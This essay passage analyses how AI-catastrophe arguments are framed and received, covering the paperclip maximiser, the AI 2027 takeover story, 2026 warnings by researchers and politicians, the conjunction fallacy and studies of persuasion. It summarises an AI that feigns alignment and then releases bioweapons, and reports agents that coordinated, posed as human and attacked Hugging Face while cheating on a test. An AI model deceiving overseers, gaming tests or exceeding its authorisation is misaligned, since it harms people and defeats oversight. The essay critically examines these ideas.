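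In LessWrong's account, a paperclip maximiser with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start manufacturing them. Its goal would be as alien as the original version's, but it would have to pay its suppliers and obey the law, at least while anyone was watching, because people could punish it if it didn't. The original version is deadly because it goes through an intelligence explosion, for which the story offers no evidence. Bostrom's paper suggests that the last stage might take days rather than years. If it took decades, people would have many chances to notice that the maximiser was behaving strangely.

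Rivals could also restrain the machine, but they wouldn't necessarily protect people. A paperclip maximiser and an equally powerful staple maximiser might divide the Earth between them rather than fight, and neither would have any reason to leave a share for humanity. People would need to have at least one powerful party on their side or remain useful to one.

The story also assumes that the machine never reconsiders its goal. In an exchange with Yudkowsky (2004) on another mailing list, Keith Henson suggested that a machine that thought about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers, and end up making magnetic storage instead. Yudkowsky answered, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" That is the right answer for a machine whose only goal is paperclips, but Henson's machine makes them as a means of keeping documents together. The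 exchange shows how easily people assume that a machine would have the same purpose they would, but it doesn't establish which kind of machine training would produce.

### Whether the story is about machines or about us

Some critics think the paperclip maximiser reflects the people who imagined it more than it reflects AI. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when people in Silicon Valley try to picture a superintelligence, they picture a company like their own, which pursues growth regardless of the harm to everyone else. He has a point, since a machine that takes everything for the sake of one number resembles a ruthless business more than a language model. But the idea could still be right, and companies provide some evidence for it, because competent ones do sometimes harm people in pursuit of a narrow target. Courts, customers and competitors can usually stop such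 companies, whereas in the story nobody has that power over the machine.

Bostrom partly agrees that the story is about our intuitions. Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, reports that Bostrom created it to expose flaws in how people think about superintelligence, which they tend to imagine as an especially clever maths nerd. It does this well by showing that anyone who thinks a brilliant machine would obviously see the point of human life needs a reason beyond its brilliance. The story is a good counterexample to a careless assumption, but that is a much more modest achievement than predicting what developers will build.

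The silly goal is deliberate. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, in an older version of the entry, explains that paperclips carry little emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. If the machine destroyed the world to win a war, listeners would blame the generals, and if it did so to cure cancer, they might argue about whether the goal excused the method. Nobody is for or against paperclips, so the example shows that the harm can occur without malice in either the goal or the machine. The drawback is that the AI looks stupid. The newer entry acknowledges that its behaviour may seem more like "super-stupidity", but says it would be stupid only for someone with human values.

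Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives a reason for taking such care to avoid a humanlike villain. Old science fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. They treated her attractiveness as a fact about her, when it depended on the mind of the viewer. The chapter also describes an experiment in which people heard about a computer whose sensors covered every part of the Earth. They consciously believed that it was unlike a human, yet still imagined it behaving like one, though less strongly than people imagining God did.

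That experiment supports using an alien goal to break the habit of assuming humanlike motives. But the habit is a mistake only to the extent that the machine really is alien. For a system that has learned from human writing, a humanlike motive is sometimes a reasonable guess, and it may be more likely than a desire to make paperclips.

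## How the images are used in public debate, and with what effect

The paperclip maximiser still appears in the news. In September 2026 the Associated Press published a survey of doomsday scenarios, which ABC News carried, and its opening sentence mentioned paperclip factories alongside an unstoppable disease and a nuclear war. But some of the best-known recent warnings don't mention paperclips, and they differ widely in how much they commit the speaker to.

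### Four ways to present the risk

| Warning | Probability | Date | How it would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement (2023) | None | None | No account, only a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the title alone | Certain, if anyone builds it | None | No account |
| *AI 2027* (2025), the "race" ending | None for the whole story | Mid-2030 | A detailed account |
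| Evan Hubinger's estimate (2026) | More than 10% | Within ten years | No account |

The Center for AI Safety's statement, which Hinton and Bengio signed, is a single sentence. It compares the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war to show how serious it is, but doesn't describe how the harm would happen, so people who fear misaligned goals and people who fear engineered diseases can both sign it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many thought other threats were more imminent. The comparison rather invites that response, because people know how a nuclear war would kill them and the statement doesn't explain how AI would.

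The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a flat prediction. It is easy to remember and implies that nobody should build superintelligence. But if people had a 70% chance of surviving superintelligence, the title would be false, even though the risk would still be far higher than most people would accept. A critic can therefore refute the title without showing that anyone should build superintelligence.

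*AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, has two endings. In the "race" ending, which Pinker quotes at length, a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases, ends poverty, and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are too much of a hindrance, releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. The story depicts deception, the pursuit of resources and the removal of obstacles in a few paragraphs.

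Pinker pointed out in late November that 2027 was about six weeks away, and that the forecasters had called it their modal, or most likely, year when they published. Their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, 2028 a 12% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the mode, but it will probably pass without the event. The year in the title also refers to the arrival of extremely capable AI, about three years before the killing. An uneventful 2027 would count against the forecasters' timetable, but not much against their view of what such an AI would do.

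### September 2026

The fourth kind of warning, a personal estimate of probability, became front-page news in September. On the 8th, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next decade above 10%.

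The science writer Philip Ball is puzzled by the impact of Coxon's and Hubinger's statements, since people had been saying similar things for years. His *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable". The presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." The statements probably had this impact partly because Coxon gave up a job to speak and Hubinger still had one to lose. A number from someone in that position is good evidence of sincerity. It is harder to use for anything else, because 10% alone doesn't show which of the argument's premises Hubinger finds likely, and an interviewer who doesn't know the premises can't ask about them.

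Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Amodei also thought AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. People could observe and survive such a takeover, unlike extinction, so the forecast is unusually easy to check, although the word "could" means that it would not be strictly false if no takeover happened.

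Franzen also cites a chart from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm aligned with the Democrats. Of roughly 2,300 respondents, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The journalist Joe Weisenthal described the results as a year's worth of changing attitudes in a week. Critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI. The chart is dated 9 September, one day after Coxon resigned. If that date is right, his posts can't explain much of the change.

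Politicians answered with images of their own. On 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Vice President Vance accepted that AI had risks but was suspicious of companies that were "begging the government to regulate them". In Prokerala's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026), he compares their request to a Trojan horse but does not explain what he thinks it conceals. Soon afterwards he told the companies not to build Frankenstein and then ask for regulation, according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*,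 sees this half-sceptical position as both an act and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump.

Frankenstein is an odd choice for an argument against regulation. If companies were building a monster, the public would have more reason to want rules, even if the companies were hypocritical in asking for them. The image does place responsibility on the makers, as many critics of the industry also do. But Mary Shelley's creature turns violent because its maker and everyone else reject it, and the catastrophe argument doesn't require a machine that feels rejected. A later part of the novel fits the debate better, when Frankenstein starts work on a second creature and then destroys it because he fears that its descendants could threaten humanity.

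### The problem of detail

Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how the catastrophe would happen. In a post that ABC News quotes, he called it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Part of the difficulty is that a specific story can never be more probable than the general claim it illustrates, because every added detail must also be true. But details also make a story easier to picture, and people tend to mistake that ease for probability.

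The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. In one version, 85% of them thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Experts make the mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and asked others how likely it was that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave a probability about three times as high.

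The "race" ending of *AI 2027* shows how fast probability drains out of a story. The numbers here are invented.

| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Probability of the story up to here |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control from people | 20% | 20% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 50% | 10% |
| It does so with biological weapons | 30% | 3% |
| It releases them in 2030 | 10% | 0.3% |
| It triggers them with a chemical spray | 5% | 0.015% |

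Someone with these beliefs should think the full story less than a thousandth as likely as the claim it starts from. A reader who finds the story gripping and comes away thinking an AI takeover is likely may have committed the fallacy. But showing that the chemical spray wouldn't work barely lowers the probability in the first line of the table. Even if biological weapons turned out to be impossible, the chance of AI killing nearly everyone would fall only from 10% to 7%, and by less if the AI could use something else.

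But a claim with no detailed story behind it can seem empty. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They think *AI 2027* has this problem despite its detail, because people underestimate exponential growth and so the pace of the story feels wrong. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried instead that vivid thought experiments are easy to talk about but the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

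One way around the problem is to give several stories and treat each as an example. The Associated Press survey does roughly this, but one of its examples illustrates a different risk. In its account of an engineered disease, which comes from RAND, people plan and carry out the attack with AI's help. A reader who finds this scenario the most convincing has good reason to worry about misuse, but no new reason to think an AI would seek power for itself.

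### Losing to a chess master

Defenders of the argument often reply that they don't need a specific story of how AI would cause catastrophe. A beginner who plays the chess program Stockfish can be almost certain of losing without knowing how. A beginner who could predict all of its moves would be as good as Stockfish. Defenders argue that people could similarly expect to lose a conflict with a superintelligence without being able to describe its plan.

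The chess analogy is a good answer to anyone who demands the exact plan, because it shows that someone can confidently predict a result without knowing the method. In chess, that confidence comes from an enormous record of games. A player rated 1,200 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in a thousand games, but nobody has a rating for humanity against a superintelligence.

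The rules of chess also settle several points that are disputed for AI. Stockfish's goal is to win, its opponent isn't allowed to unplug it, and both sides start with the same pieces. In a conflict with AI, people would start with nearly all the resources, such as power stations, chip factories and armies. Most casual players could beat Stockfish if it had only a king and two pawns against a full set, so skill can't overcome every disadvantage. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how many of these resources people have handed over to AI systems by the time a conflict begins, and on whether the AI could take the rest by persuasion or hacking.

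A critic can also reasonably ask for a general explanation of how an AI would defeat humanity, even if no one can give the full plan. A chess coach can't tell a beginner which move will lose the game, but can explain that beginners leave pieces undefended and that strong players take them. Defenders can offer similar explanations, such as that an AI might gain money and allies before anyone knew it was an opponent. If every such explanation failed under scrutiny, that would be evidence against the general claim. So the chess analogy supports the disempowerment premise for people who already accept that a far more capable AI will be in conflict with humanity, but it gives no reason to expect that conflict.

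### Whether the scenarios are preposterous

When Pinker called most doom scenarios preposterous, his first example was the paperclip maximiser that uses human bodies as raw material. The scenario deserves this criticism as a forecast, because an AI that wanted matter would find very little of it in people, but Bostrom offered it as an illustration. *AI 2027* was intended as a forecast, so Pinker's criticism of it is stronger. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, is just as dismissive. He told the Associated Press that the arguments were science fiction, "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking", and useful to AI companies for recruiting.

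Alexander's reply to Pinker mainly defended the claim that AI will surpass people and reviewed Pinker's record. In 2023, for example, Pinker noted that chatbots couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. AI systems now solve famous problems in mathematics, so the reply is strong against anyone who finds superhuman AI preposterous in itself. It does much less to support a story about silent plagues and drones, which also requires the AI to want people out of the way. Pinker's ridicule is justified against the last line of the table above, but Alexander's evidence supports a claim that even the first line depends on.

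Franzen takes a third position. He accepts that AI may become powerful enough to threaten humanity, but expects that any such AI would be intelligent enough to value human life. The orthogonality thesis was designed to counter this inference from intelligence to good values. His better reason for optimism is that people would probably have comparably powerful AI systems on their side. But those systems would have to be aligned, which can't be taken for granted if the companies that trained the threatening AI also trained them by the same methods.

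### Whether the warnings are advertising

Ball thinks the industry has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity on everyone else. On his account, technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and a product that might end the world fits that myth perfectly. He objects less to the probabilities than to the assumption that the people who build AI must know best what it will do.

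Alexander distinguishes three versions of the suspicion. The companies might be hyping their products, since an AI that could kill everyone could surely handle a customer's paperwork. They might be distracting people from the harm AI does now. Or they might want regulations that only large, well-connected companies could satisfy, which seems close to what Vance had in mind. Alexander thinks all three are clearly false, and gives two main kinds of evidence:

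- Researchers with no company to promote are worried too. Many of those in the large surveys are academics. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.
- The company leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the risk in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology at all.

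Alexander adds that these would be remarkably stupid plots. Few other industries, if any, seem to advertise by telling customers that their products may kill them.

This evidence refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell AI. The argument is also much older than the industry, and Ball traces the warnings back to Bostrom's 2014 book. But a sincere warning can still be good for business, and it can crowd out other experts. Alexander's points about motives don't answer Ball's complaint about whose expertise counts. A financial interest also doesn't always push people towards alarm. Yann LeCun, for example, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

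Motives are a poor guide to whether the argument is sound, but they matter more when a company recommends a particular law. Someone who suspects that the law is a Trojan horse can check whether it would cost a small competitor proportionally more than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI, and whether it would bind the companies that asked for it.

### Whether "rogue" misleads

Journalists often write that an AI agent has "gone rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hinders understanding. The word suggests a servant who has turned against its master, but in the best-known incident, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because they were trying to cheat on a test. The word also draws attention away from the people in charge. OpenAI seems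 to have known about another incident for months before the public did.

These are good reasons to be careful with the word "rogue", but "malfunction" would also be misleading, because the agents in these incidents coordinated with one another and, in some cases, pretended to be human. "Rogue" is accurate if it only means that they did things nobody had authorised.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar but broader complaint. They reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, and found many that defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness. One paper assumed that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its own mortality. They also found little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. This is fair criticism of those papers, but the review covered only journal articles in two databases. It left out the books, reports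 and blogs where people such as Bostrom, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky developed most of the argument. In those works, they explicitly avoid relying on consciousness.

It is less clear that humanlike language affects what the public believes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", for example, while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the views the researchers measured, including views about who is responsible when AI does harm. The experiment didn't test the word "rogue", and years of headlines might have more effect than a single reading.

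### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

*Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued much the same in *Scientific American* that year. If they are right, warnings about extinction make people care less about biased software, false information and lost jobs.

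Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

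The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In the second, people who saw them thought the harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The third, larger experiment found no such drop. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

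The results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But front-page space and legislators' time are limited. Even if people can become more worried about both kinds of risk at once, a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Bareis and colleagues are mainly concerned with this competition for political attention, and point out that the president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament. To test that version of the charge, researchers would have to follow laws, budgets and news coverage over several years.

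### What changes people's minds

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 warnings about AI on 1,063 Americans, showing them four at a time and asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. The researchers suggest that people dismiss a message with a phrase like "everyone dies" to defend themselves against the thought of death.

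This method can only rank messages against one another, so the one in last place might still persuade a lot of people. A survey by Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, suggests that the book's argument can. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard and then answered objections and questions for about 50 minutes. Before and after, 89 members of the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and people who knew less about the subject moved more:

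| Familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The median rose from 50% to 70%, which looks more dramatic only because people chose from broad bands and the middle person moved up one. There was no comparison group, the speaker was one of the two researchers, and people put off by the title presumably didn't attend. The pattern in the table could mean that the case is persuasive when people first hear it properly, or that newcomers don't yet know the best objections. There were only ten experts, two of whom changed their answers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

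Hou and colleagues had a separate group of 97 people read extracts from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether the reading changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is much closer to the subject of the catastrophe argument. The result on society is more reliable than the one on testing, because the researchers asked the same question about society before and after the reading but changed the question about testing.

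A real incident may persuade people better than any of these images. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August. In the first, the organisers supported their case with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second, they replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risks no longer seemed implausible to them. They began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though the new script had also mentioned Hollywood. Engagious changed several things between the rounds and published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

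The attack is evidence that AI agents can break rules together on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that a future AI would disempower humanity, and an audience that infers the second from the first has skipped most of Carlsmith's premises. Campaigners may not need the audience to draw that conclusion to win support for their policies. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including safety tests and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

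Making a danger feel close also doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story, with an AI system's help, about how a distant problem would affect their own lives. One experiment was about cuts to science funding and the other about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one made the problems feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. But support for related policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and by 0.54 for the cyberattack. Nobody has published the same experiment about an AI takeover. Writing such a story would probably make a takeover feel closer, whether its true probability was 40% or 0.1%.
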